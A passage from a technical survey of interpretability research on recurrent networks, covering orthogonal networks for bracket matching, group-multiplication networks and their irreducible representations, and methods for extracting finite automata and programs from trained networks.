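Orthogonal matrices preserve the dot product of any two states, since $(Qh)^\top(Qs) = h^\top Q^\top Q s = h^\top s$. The distance between two states is therefore the same after a long phrase as before it, whereas in the two-letter network it shrinks with every letter.

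We can also compute from the weights how much a word or phrase changes the state. For a random state $s$ of length 1,

$$\text{average of } |Qs - s|^2 = \frac{1}{n}\lVert Q - I\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert Q - I\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $Q - I$. Bernardy and Lappin call this sum the average effect.

Bernardy and Lappin trained a network with 50 units on Linzen and colleagues' task of predicting a verb's number, with the right answers as labels. To save parameters, they let each word rotate at most three planes. The error rate was well under 1% with up to 12 attractors, although few sentences have that many. Linzen and colleagues' LSTM was wrong 17.6% of the time with four attractors. Bernardy and Lappin did not train an LSTM on the task themselves, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

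Words that matter for agreement tended to have larger effects (6.38 for "is" and 7.75 for "which") than other words (1.44 for "the" and 0.22 for a full stop). The matrices of singular nouns also tended to be closer to one another than to those of plural nouns. These patterns are plausible, but they don't explain how the network ignores 12 attractors.

The explanation is more complete for brackets. Bernardy and Lappin trained networks of the same size on strings with five types of bracket nested up to three deep, then tested them on strings nested up to ten deep. Here an attractor is an opening bracket of another type between the two brackets of a pair. The orthogonal networks stayed accurate as the number of attractors grew, while a network with unrestricted matrices got steadily worse.

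This is because, for each of the five bracket types, the closing bracket is almost exactly the inverse of the opening one. The matrices for "(" and ")" each have an average effect of more than 14, but their product has an effect of only 0.06. A completed pair therefore hardly changes the state, so it hardly interferes with the memory of brackets that are still open.

Bernardy and Lappin gave this explanation after seeing the results, but we can derive a prediction from the weights alone. Dividing the effects by 50 and taking the square root shows that one bracket typically moves the state by 0.54 and a completed pair by about 0.035. The test strings have 20 characters, so at most nine completed pairs can come between an opening bracket and its partner. Orthogonal matrices don't magnify errors, so together these pairs typically move the state by no more than about 0.3, even if all their errors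 add up. The same estimate applies to nesting depths that never occurred in training.

### The cost of having inverses

In *Assessing the Unitary RNN as an End-to-End Compositional Model of Syntax* (Bernardy and Lappin, 2022), LSTMs generally predicted the next symbol better than unitary networks on both artificial languages in the study, even though the unitary networks had good memory for brackets and a lower maximum error rate on them. The other language has the pattern $a^m b^n c^m d^n$, modelled on crossed dependencies between nouns and verbs in Swiss German. Both types of network fitted the training strings but made some errors on longer ones, where LSTMs tended to do better.

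*Reversible Recurrent Neural Networks* (MacKay, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) describes a general problem with inverses. If every word has one and the last word can always be read from the state, we can read that word, undo it, read the word before it, and so on back to the beginning. The state must therefore contain the whole text, which eventually exceeds its capacity. As this argument implies, the paper's networks that could not forget failed to repeat each token one step later when their capacity was limited. They also did worse than plain recurrent networks at predicting words in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text.

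Brackets avoid the problem because the network only has to track which ones are still open. A completed pair can cancel out, even though this makes "()" and "[]" indistinguishable afterwards. Such cancellation is possible less often in ordinary text, because the last few words nearly always help to predict the next one.

Recent designs keep only some of the algebra. In *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) compute a matrix from each input's vector, without requiring the matrix to have an inverse. After training on sequences of at most ten inputs, their unrestricted model perfectly simulated randomly generated 50-state machines over 500 inputs, while an LSTM did little better than chance. The number of parameters grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, reaching about 16.8 million with 256 units and 256-dimensional word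 vectors.

*Subgroups of U(d) Induce Natural RNN and Transformer Architectures* (Nunley, 2026) makes the hidden state itself an orthogonal matrix. In a single training run of each model on a small collection of Shakespeare's text, this network reached 2.539 bits per character and an LSTM of similar size reached 2.594. But the rotation a character causes depends on the current state, so a character no longer corresponds to one fixed element of the group, and a researcher can't calculate a string's effect in advance by multiplying its characters' rotations.

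## Networks trained to multiply group elements

Cantrell looked for a group in networks trained on tweets, where nobody knows which group to expect or whether there is one. Other researchers start from a known group and train a network to output the product of a sequence of its elements. They can then use the mathematics of the group to infer what the network might store and, under some conditions, to predict the order in which it learns.

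### The six symmetries of a triangle

An equilateral triangle has six symmetries: doing nothing, rotating by 120 or 240 degrees, and reflecting across one of three axes. They form a group. A group representation assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. The obvious choice here is the matrices that move the points of the plane. With the triangle's centre at the origin and one corner on the horizontal axis, the rotation by 120 degrees and the reflection across that axis are

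$$R = \begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Reflecting and then rotating gives $RS$, whose top right entry is $\sqrt3/2$. Rotating first gives $SR$, where the same entry is $-\sqrt3/2$, so the order matters.

Two representations use one number per element. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every element. The sign representation assigns −1 to the reflections and 1 to the rest, which matches the group's multiplication because the product of two reflections is a rotation and $(-1)(-1) = 1$.

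These three are the group's irreps, the representations that cannot be split into smaller ones. Every other representation consists of copies of them. For example, each symmetry also permutes a list of all six symmetries, which gives a 6 × 6 matrix. In suitable coordinates, these matrices split into the trivial irrep, the sign irrep and two copies of the two-dimensional one.

The group Fourier transform does the same for a list of numbers $x[g]$, one for each element $g$. The coefficient for the irrep $\rho$ is

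$$\hat x[\rho] = \sum_g \rho(g)^\dagger\, x[g]$$

where the dagger transposes the matrix and conjugates any complex entries. A one-hot list, with a 1 for "doing nothing" and 0 elsewhere, has the coefficients 1, 1 and the 2 × 2 identity matrix. That makes six numbers again, so nothing is lost. Subtracting the average, 1/6, from every entry sets the trivial coefficient to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged. For a cyclic group, such as the hours on a clock under addition, this is the ordinary Fourier transform, and each irrep is a frequency.

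### Two elements: irreps or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small feedforward networks and transformers to multiply two group elements, $a$ and $b$. They proposed that the networks look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, and score each possible answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. If $c$ is right, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. In the triangle's two-dimensional irrep, the right answer scores 2 and the others score 0 or −1.

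The main network multiplied permutations of five items, which form a group with 120 elements. The traces of two irreducible representations (irreps) accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its output scores. Removing the hidden-layer directions for $\rho(ab)$, the matrix that represents the product $ab$ in the larger irrep, raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 of random guessing. But networks that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different irreps.

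In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) found another algorithm in the same kind of network. It uses cosets. A coset is the set we get by multiplying every element of a subgroup, a smaller group inside the group, by one fixed element. For example, the permutations that move item 1 to position 5 form a coset. Suppose the first permutation moves item 1 to position $p$, and the second moves the item in position $q$ to position 5. Their product moves item 1 to position 5 exactly when $p = q$. If each position has a different number assigned to it, a unit can test this by adding the number for $p$ and subtracting the number for $q$, which gives zero only when the positions are the same.

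Stander and colleagues found that the inputs to nearly all the units were almost constant on the cosets of some subgroup. They found no matrix multiplication except for the sign irrep. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which responds to any sum other than zero, the loss fell. The coset account is a good explanation for this drop, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

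Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, concluded that both teams had described part of the same structure. The triangle shows how this can happen. Its two-dimensional irrep moves the three corners among themselves. Suppose a unit's weight for the symmetry $g$ is the position, along a fixed direction, of the corner where $g$ moves corner 1. This weight comes from a single irrep and is the same for all symmetries that move corner 1 to the same place, which form a coset. In the networks for five items, Wu and colleagues found units that followed this pattern with five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

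They then tested the explanations by turning them into proofs of accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the right answer's lead over the next-highest score. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this bound, the real network must be right.

For 45% of 100 trained networks, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while running a network on all 14,400 pairs took 2.20 seconds. The coset explanation gave no accuracy guarantee for any network. This doesn't refute that explanation, because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation doesn't specify.

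The new explanation also gave no useful guarantee for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these and found that many lacked some of the expected units or combined them inconsistently. The interventions of Stander and colleagues had been less informative. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, the results were in the same direction as before.

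### Which irrep a network learns next

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extend the task from two elements to $k$. They encode each element by permuting the entries of one fixed vector $x$, and train the network to output the encoding of the product. All sequences of $k$ elements count equally, and for the symmetries of the triangle with $k = 10$ there are about 60 million.

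No linear network can solve this task, because it can only add up the contributions of single elements, and a single element carries no information about the product. If the other elements are random, the product is equally likely to be any element of the group, whatever that single element is.

The theory covers networks with one hidden layer that read the whole sequence at once. A hidden unit adds up one number for each element and applies a polynomial of degree $k$. For two elements that contribute $p$ and $q$, squaring gives

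$$(p+q)^2 = p^2 + 2pq + q^2$$

Only $2pq$ depends on both elements. For longer sequences, likewise, only the product of all $k$ numbers is useful.

If training starts from tiny weights, the error falls in steps. Each small unit turns towards the weights whose output correlates best with the remaining error. Some units then grow quickly, the error drops, and the other units turn to what is left. Marchetti and colleagues proved that the best weights at each step come from a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if it has one). It is the irrep, among those not yet learned, with the highest score:

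$$\text{score}(\rho) = \frac{\lVert \hat x[\rho]\rVert^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho\, n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}$$

The numerator uses the largest factor by which the coefficient matrix can stretch a vector. In the denominator, $n_\rho$ is the dimension of the irrep, and $C_\rho$ is 1 for real irreps and 2 for complex ones.

The exponents come from the $k+1$ weight vectors of a unit, one for each input position and one for the output. Each vector contributes a factor of $\lVert\hat x[\rho]\rVert$. Because the total size of the vectors is fixed, each also contributes a factor of $1/\sqrt{n_\rho}$, which is smaller for larger irreps. The Fourier sum multiplies the result by $n_\rho$, which leaves $n_\rho / n_\rho^{(k+1)/2} = 1/n_\rho^{(k-1)/2}$.

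With a one-hot encoding, the numerator is 1 for every irrep that the network has to learn, so only the dimension matters for the triangle:

| Sequence length | Sign irrep | Two-dimensional irrep |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.04 |

The network should therefore learn the sign first, and the advantage of the small irrep should increase with length. Marchetti and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on lengths 2 to 5. They also varied the size of the starting weights with length and changed the learning rate after length 2, so the delays are not strictly comparable.

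A different encoding can reverse the order. If the two-dimensional irrep's coefficient is 1.5 times the sign irrep's, its score is 2.4 times the sign irrep's at length 2 and 3.8 times at length 10.

Marchetti and colleagues suggest that Chughtai and colleagues saw no strict order from small to large irreps because the effect is weak for pairs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the group of permutations of five items has two real four-dimensional irreps with the same score under a one-hot encoding, yet Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one much more often. Wu and colleagues' account explains the difference, since a complete set contains at least 25 units for the irrep learned more often and at least 100 for the other.

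The proof requires an encoding whose entries add up to zero, no ties between scores, and starting weights that shrink towards zero. It also assumes that training strictly alternates between turning and growing. To extend the result from one step to all of training, Marchetti and colleagues assume that growing units stay with their irrep. They observed this approximately in experiments, most clearly with small starting weights.

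ReLU networks learned in a similar order, although ReLU is not a polynomial. Tanh networks also did so on sequences of three elements, but on sequences of two they seemed to learn several irreps at once. The Taylor expansion of tanh around zero has a cubic term but lacks the squared term that the mechanism needs to multiply two elements.

### Why reading everything at once is expensive

Two units can cancel the unwanted terms $p^2$ and $q^2$, because $(p+q)^2 - (p-q)^2 = 4pq$. Multiplying $k$ numbers in this way takes $2^{k-1}$ units, which is the proven minimum. A product of ten numbers therefore needs 512 units.

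A network needs several such products. For a cyclic group with $|G|$ elements and the activation $z^k$, Marchetti and colleagues constructed an exact solution with

$$(k+1)\,2^{k-1}\left\lfloor \frac{|G|}{2}\right\rfloor$$

units. For the cyclic group of order 5, this is 12 units at length 2 and 11,264 at length 10. These widths are sufficient, and a somewhat narrower network might also manage, but the doubling with each additional element is unavoidable for a solution built from such products. In 2,205 training runs with sequences of two to six elements, the width needed for near-perfect learning grew roughly as the formula implies. Some narrower networks still did well with partial solutions.

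### A recurrent solution of constant width

A recurrent network can avoid this growth by multiplying one element at a time. Marchetti and colleagues start from a two-layer network that multiplies pairs perfectly, with the input weights $W_{\text{left}}$ and $W_{\text{right}}$ for the two elements and the output weights $W_{\text{out}}$. From these they build an Elman network that squares its units. After the first two elements, its update is

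$$h_i = \big(W_{\text{mix}}\, h_{i-1} + W_{\text{right}}\, x_{g_i}\big)^2, \qquad W_{\text{mix}} = W_{\text{left}} W_{\text{out}}$$

where $x_{g_i}$ is the encoding of the element at position $i$ and the square applies to each unit separately. Multiplying the old state by $W_{\text{out}}$ gives the encoding of the product so far. $W_{\text{left}}$ then feeds this back in as the left factor of the next multiplication. The 12 units that multiply two elements of the cyclic group of order 5 are therefore enough for ten elements, or a thousand.

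The mixing matrix has a simple structure. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of unit $i$'s left input weights with unit $j$'s output weights. Each unit's weights come from one irrep, and weights from different irreps have a dot product of zero (apart from complex conjugates, which belong together). For the triangle, we can check this with the sign irrep and the top left entry of the two-dimensional one:

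| | Nothing | 120° | 240° | Reflection 1 | Reflection 2 | Reflection 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Top left entry | 1 | −½ | −½ | 1 | −½ | −½ |

Multiplying the rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 1 − ½ − ½ − 1 + ½ + ½ = 0. Units with different irreps therefore never influence one another. If we sort the units by irrep, the nonzero entries of $W_{\text{mix}}$ all lie in square blocks along its diagonal.

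This construction proves that suitable weights exist, but the theorem about learning covers only two-layer networks. For recurrent networks, the evidence that training finds this solution comes from experiments on one family of groups, pairs of numbers in which each number is added separately modulo the same n. The trained networks acquired irreps one at a time, and their mixing matrices became approximately block-diagonal. Marchetti and colleagues call this "partial empirical evidence". The order of multiplication doesn't matter in these groups and every irrep is one-dimensional, so the experiments can't show whether recurrent networks also learn matrix-valued irreps or prefer small ones. Unlike the exact construction, a trained network also makes small errors and feeds them back in at every step.

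The solution is even smaller if each element has its own update matrix, as in the switched networks of Foerster and colleagues. *Yggdrasil* (2026) proves that a recurrent layer can track the product by using the matrices of a group representation as its updates. Two units are enough for the triangle. If the state starts at a point that lies 30 degrees above the horizontal axis, the six symmetries move it to the six corners of a regular hexagon, so its position identifies the product.

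### A proof that units settle on one irrep

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) analyses how two-layer networks learn to multiply pairs of group elements, without assuming that each unit stays with one irrep. The networks use squared units and one-hot inputs, and train on the complete multiplication table. The paper proves that, with probability 1 over random starting weights, each unit ends up with a single irrep and its complex conjugate.

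They also proved that the unit's Fourier coefficients become matrices of rank one, each the product of a column and a row. Such a unit responds to where an element moves a particular vector, measured along a particular direction. Wu and colleagues had found this form by inspecting trained networks.

The theorem describes endless training on a simplified penalty, which is a good approximation only while the network's scores are small. He and colleagues showed that training on the real penalty stays close to training on the simplified one for a limited time. They proved that a sufficiently wide network then gives the right answer for every pair if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. For other groups, they observed this only in experiments.

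More units settled on larger irreps, even though a unit could eventually achieve better results with a small one. Random starting weights have a larger component in a large irrep, and this head start outweighed the small irrep's advantage. The formula for the best achievable result gives the triangle's two irreps a ratio of 0.71 to 1, the same as Marchetti and colleagues' score at length 2. This finding is compatible with Marchetti and colleagues' finding, because a network can learn a small irrep first even if most units settle on larger ones. The starting weights also differ, because He and colleagues keep each weight vector at a fixed length, while Marchetti and colleagues let the weights grow from almost nothing.

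For groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, He and colleagues proved that each unit learns the irrep that is strongest in it at the start of training. In principle, a researcher could therefore predict what each unit will learn before training begins. Researchers can't yet do this for groups in general. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a collection of problems for mathematicians, lists the choice of irreps as an open problem and notes that researchers still discover it only after training.

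### Operations that cannot be undone

Most tasks in language are not reversible, though some are, such as keeping track of objects that people swap between boxes. A newline, for example, resets a count of the characters in a line to zero, whatever the count was. This reset has no inverse, so no group representation can include it. Marchetti and colleagues propose extending their theory to resets next, and then to the nested rules of grammars.

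Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied a milder case in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, training a small transformer to multiply two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 165. Multiplying by some numbers loses information. With remainders after division by 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12. No number undoes multiplication by 12 either, so the algorithm Chughtai and colleagues proposed has no $c^{-1}$ with which to test the answer 12.

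However, some smaller sets of numbers still form groups. The numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form one in which 6 is the identity. For example, 6 × 12 = 72, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 15. The inverse of 12 is 3, because their product, 36, leaves a remainder of 6. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transformer first determines which small group the answer belongs to and then applies the irrep algorithm inside it. In each of the larger groups, a few frequencies accounted for over 94% of the variation in the number vectors, and the irreps of the small groups explained much of the variation in the output scores.

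This approach works because multiplying by 3 discards only part of the information. A newline discards the whole count, leaving no smaller group to analyse with irreps.

The theory of learning also assumes that all sequences are equally common in the training data. This makes single elements uninformative, so Marchetti and colleagues can ignore every term except the full product. In text, some words are far more frequent than others, and a single word is often very informative about what comes next. A network can therefore reduce its penalty considerably before it learns to combine words, and the theorem does not cover this kind of learning even when every operation can be undone.

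## Finite automata inside networks trained on regular languages

A finite automaton can include resets, such as a newline, which a group cannot. It has a limited number of states, one of which is the starting state. A table gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol, and each state has a fixed output, such as "accept" or "reject". If some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in a set, that set is a regular language.

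A standard example is parity: does a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones? Two states are enough for strings of any length:

| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | reject | Even | Odd |
| Odd | accept | Odd | Even |

A reset symbol that always leads to "Even" would only add another column to the transition table. Balanced brackets of unlimited depth are not a regular language, because an automaton would need a separate state for every possible number of open brackets.

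A recurrent network also moves from state to state as it reads, but its states are vectors of real numbers, so there may be infinitely many. To describe it as a finite automaton, we have to sort its hidden states into finitely many groups that meet two conditions:

- All states in a group give the same output.
- For each symbol, all states in a group move to the same next group.

If both conditions hold for every state the network can reach, the automaton predicts the network's output for every string, however long.

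### Dividing up the state space

A ReLU network with two units can compute parity. These weights are hand-built:

$$p = h_{(1)} - 2h_{(2)}, \qquad h_{(1)} \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(p + x), \qquad h_{(2)} \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(p + x - 1)$$

Here $x$ is the symbol just read, and the output is the value of $p$ after the update, which is 1 for odd and 0 for even:

| String so far | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
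|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only three hidden states occur. Two of them, (0, 0) and (2, 1), have the same output, and both move to (0, 0) after a 0 and to (1, 0) after a 1. Merging them gives the two-state automaton.

The hidden states of a trained network are less tidy, and the researcher has to decide where one group ends and the next begins. Lee Giles and colleagues extracted automata from recurrent networks as early as 1992, work that Barez and colleagues count as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each unit into equal intervals, which cuts the state space into boxes. Their method starts in the box that contains the initial state, feeds in each symbol, records which box the network moves to, and continues from there. It uses one hidden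 state from each box to represent the whole box. With three intervals per unit, the three states of the hand-built network fall into separate boxes and the method works. A box that contained both (1, 0) and (2, 1) would mix odd strings with even ones.

Other researchers recorded the hidden states that a network visits and grouped them with a clustering algorithm such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) points out that both approaches fix the groups in advance and cannot correct them if they are too coarse. Making the boxes smaller requires a lot of computation. Omlin and Giles demonstrated their method on networks with eight units, but with 50 units even two intervals per unit produce $2^{50}$ boxes, about a quadrillion.

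### Queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues instead used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* builds an automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query returns the correct classification of a string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton misclassifies. We can answer a membership query by running the trained network, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to check.

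On the hand-built parity network, L\* proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the network on the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts only 1, so the automaton needs at least two states, one for the empty string and one for 1.
2. It runs the network on 10 and 11 to find out where the second state leads. The network accepts 10 and rejects 11, so a 0 leaves the second state unchanged and a 1 leads back to the first. This completes a two-state automaton.

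The automaton is correct, but L\* has looked at only five strings. The equivalence query that follows compares the automaton with a rough division of the network's state space, and both may be wrong:

1. At first, all hidden states belong to one region. The initial state (0, 0) matches "Even". After a 1, the network is at (1, 0), still in the same region, but the automaton is at "Odd". One region now matches two states of the automaton, so either the automaton or the division is wrong.
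2. The network itself settles the matter. It rejects the empty string and accepts 1, as the automaton predicts. The division was too coarse, and the algorithm splits the region.
3. Suppose the new boundary is at 0.5 on unit 1. Then the state after 11, (2, 1), is in the same region as (1, 0), although the automaton is back at "Even". The network rejects 11, so the automaton is right again, and the algorithm makes another split.
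4. With three regions there are no more conflicts, and the algorithm accepts the automaton. Two regions correspond to "Even", which is allowed.

If the network had contradicted the automaton in one of these checks, the string would have been a counterexample, and L\* would have used it to build a larger automaton. Every counterexample is genuine because the network has classified it. Acceptance is less reliable, since the automaton and the division can agree with each other but not with the network. In one experiment, the algorithm accepted a two-state automaton that matched an LSTM poorly.

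Weiss and colleagues applied the method to GRUs trained on the seven Tomita grammars, a benchmark of small regular languages that includes one similar to parity. It recovered the correct automaton for each in under two seconds. They also trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on randomly generated languages whose automata have five or ten states. For 36 of these networks, the method extracted an automaton for exactly the target language within 30 seconds. On networks of this kind, extraction by dividing units into intervals had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states yet covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols.

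How the method searches for counterexamples matters most when interesting strings are rare. For networks trained on letters and balanced brackets, L\* produced automata that were correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. It reached depth 8 in 400 seconds. When Weiss and colleagues searched random strings for counterexamples instead, it reached only depth 2 for a GRU and depth 3 for an LSTM.

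### Errors in apparently perfect networks

The search also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. The three networks in this table classified all of their training strings correctly (20,000 or 40,000) and all of their 2,000 test strings:

| Target language | A string the network wrongly accepts | Search time for this string |
|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 25.net | 1.6 seconds |
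| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | aca11 | 85 seconds |
| Lists in square brackets, without nesting | [[,] | 7 seconds |

In the second case, L\* proposed the correct automaton for the target language after 9.5 seconds. Someone comparing it with the network on the test set would have found no disagreement and might have concluded that the network had learned the language. The extraction continued until the time limit and produced a 118-state automaton that agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of sampled strings of every length tested, so the additional states describe real, though unwanted, behaviour of the network.

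These examples show that errors exist but not how common they are, which a mechanistic estimate of accuracy would show. Also, not every trained network has a small automaton. For the email network, L\* reached 134 states, and this automaton was hardly better than chance even on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

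### Weighted automata for text

A language model outputs probabilities, so an automaton that imitates one needs a probability for every next token in each of its states. Hidden states rarely give exactly equal probabilities, so an algorithm that created a new state for every small difference would never stop adding states. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) therefore adapts L\* to ignore differences within a chosen tolerance.

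With a tolerance of 0.1, the probabilities 0.30 and 0.38 count as equal, and so do 0.38 and 0.46, but 0.30 and 0.46 do not. The algorithm therefore requires every pair in a group to match, and splits a group further if the same token would lead its members to different groups. The resulting automata often did better on two standard measures of prediction quality than those from an earlier method based on matrix decomposition.

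An automaton can also keep a weight for each state instead of being in one state at a time. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Language Tasks*, extracted automata of this type from two LSTMs, which were text classifiers rather than language models. One sorts news titles into seven topics, and the other labels Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. Wei and colleagues ran each LSTM on its training texts, recorded the class probabilities after every word, and grouped these outputs into 40 clusters for the news titles and 20 for the comments. Each cluster is a state. For each word $w$, the matrix $E_w$ contains the proportion of times that the word took the LSTM from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$. The automaton's output for a text is then

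$$I\,E_{w_1}E_{w_2}\cdots E_{w_n}F$$

where the row vector $I$ marks the starting state and $F$ lists the average class probabilities of each cluster.

Most words are too rare to fill such a matrix. Wei and colleagues estimate that half of the 20,317 words in the news data occur no more than about twice, while a matrix for 40 clusters has 40 rows. How they filled the gaps had a large effect on how often the automaton chose the same class as the LSTM, shown here in percent:

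| Method | News titles | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fill missing rows with zeros | 26 | 57 |
| Give every next state the same probability | 60 | 86 |
| Copy from similar states, or stay in the same state | 80 | 91 |
| As above, with an extra tendency to stay for every word | 82 | 92 |
| As above, with altered copies of the training texts | 84 | 94 |

The best automaton disagrees with the news classifier on about one title in six. The LSTMs classified 81% of the titles and 90% of the comments correctly. A bag-of-words classifier came close to the accuracy of the networks that labelled reviews, so it would help to know how often such a classifier agrees with these LSTMs.

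Grouping states by their current output also discards information that the network may need later. If "not" leaves the output in the same cluster, the automaton responds to "good" as it would have without "not". L\* avoids this by also comparing the outputs that states produce after further input.

### From networks to Python programs

An automaton with hundreds of states is hard to read even if it is correct, and a short program can be clearer. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that writes such programs automatically. It has four steps:

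1. Train recurrent networks of different sizes on a task and search for a small one that solves it.
2. Simplify the weights. MIPS looks for equivalent coordinates for the hidden state in which many weights are 0 or 1. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer.
3. Translate the hidden states into integers or bits. If a unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the differences are multiples of 1.5, so the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
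4. Make a table of how these integers or bits change with each input, find a short formula that fits it, and put the formula into a Python loop.

For parity, MIPS produced a program that stores one bit and flips it whenever the input is 1. For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS translated into two bits, the current digit of the sum and the carry. Michaud and colleagues used the verification language Dafny to prove that this program adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly.

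Some of the programs are less natural. The one for a running sum starts at 884, subtracts each number it reads, and outputs 884 minus the result. This is correct, and it takes this form because a network can store a total with any offset and either sign.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Its success depended strongly on the type of task:

| Type of task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Sum of all numbers, or of the last two to seven | 7 of 7 |
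| Repeat the current input or an earlier one | 7 of 7 |
| Add two numbers written in base 2 to 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Running sum, remainder after division by 3 to 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Largest or smallest number so far | 0 of 2 |
| Most frequent number so far | 0 of 3 |

Michaud and colleagues had left out every task that they could not train a network to solve, so the networks' performance does not explain most of these failures. They identify two main problems. In some networks the hidden states are almost on a regular grid, but noise or nonlinearity puts a few of them in the wrong place. The table then contains a few wrong integers, and no simple formula fits it, although a person might still recognise the pattern. Other networks aren't finite automata in any useful sense. Those trained to find the most frequent number, for example, use continuous quantities that have no natural translation into integers.

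Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program was right, and did not compare it with the network on longer lists. Rounding the weights removes small errors that could build up in the network over many steps, so a program may be right where the network it came from is wrong, and would then fail to predict the network's output.

### How an automaton forms during training

Extracting an automaton from a finished network describes the network, but doesn't explain why one trained only on short strings would contain an automaton that also works for long ones. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied this question by extracting an automaton after every pass through the training data.

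A ReLU network with 100 units was trained on the parity of all strings of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 strings. An automaton was then extracted by giving each string its own state and merging states whose hidden vectors were almost identical. Early in training there were few states, because the small starting weights kept the hidden vectors close together. The number of states then grew until the automaton was a complete tree, with a separate branch for each string. This tree is a lookup table that gives the right answer for every training string but does not define an answer after an eleventh symbol.

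Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged, every symbol led from an existing state to an existing state, so the automaton was finite. At that moment the loss on long strings dropped suddenly for all tested lengths, from 25 to 10,000 symbols. The network now gave the right answer for strings 1,000 times as long as any in its training data.

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by continuity. Suppose two strings should have the same output and the network already gets one right. Nearby hidden states have similar outputs, so moving the other string's state closer to the first string's also moves its output closer to the right answer. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the penalty by bringing the two states together.

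To turn this into a formula, they ignored the details of the architecture. Their model treats the two hidden states as points that training can move freely. Suppose the training data contain $N$ continuations that can follow either string. For each of them, a smooth function turns the hidden state into the output after that continuation, and training can change these functions freely too. If the functions are approximately linear near the two points, the squared distance between the points at the end of training is

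$$D = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + B^2}, \qquad A = d_0^2 - rN s_0^2, \qquad B^2 = rN\,\delta^2$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $d_0$ is the distance between the two states at the start of training.
- $s_0^2$ is the squared difference between their outputs at the start, divided by $d_0^2$ and averaged over the continuations.
- $r$ is the speed at which the hidden states learn, relative to the output functions.
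- $\delta^2$ is the squared difference between the right outputs for the two strings, averaged over the continuations.

The states merge if $D$ is zero, which requires $B = 0$ and a negative $A$. For example, let $d_0^2$ be 1 and $rNs_0^2$ be 3, so that $A = -2$. If the correct outputs always agree, $B$ is 0 and $D = -1 + 1 = 0$. If they sometimes differ and $B$ is 1, then $D = -1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 0.41$, and the states stay apart. With much less data, $rNs_0^2$ might be only 0.5, which makes $A$ 0.5. Then, even if the outputs always agree, $D$ is 0.5 and the states stay apart.

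Small starting weights make $A$ negative more easily. Let $G$, a number below 1, be the average factor by which one update shrinks distances before training. Van Rossem and Saxe estimate that $d_0^2$ is proportional to $G^m$ and $s_0^2$ to $G^n$, where $m$ is the length of the shorter string and $n$ the length of the shortest continuation. The condition for a merger becomes

$$\delta = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

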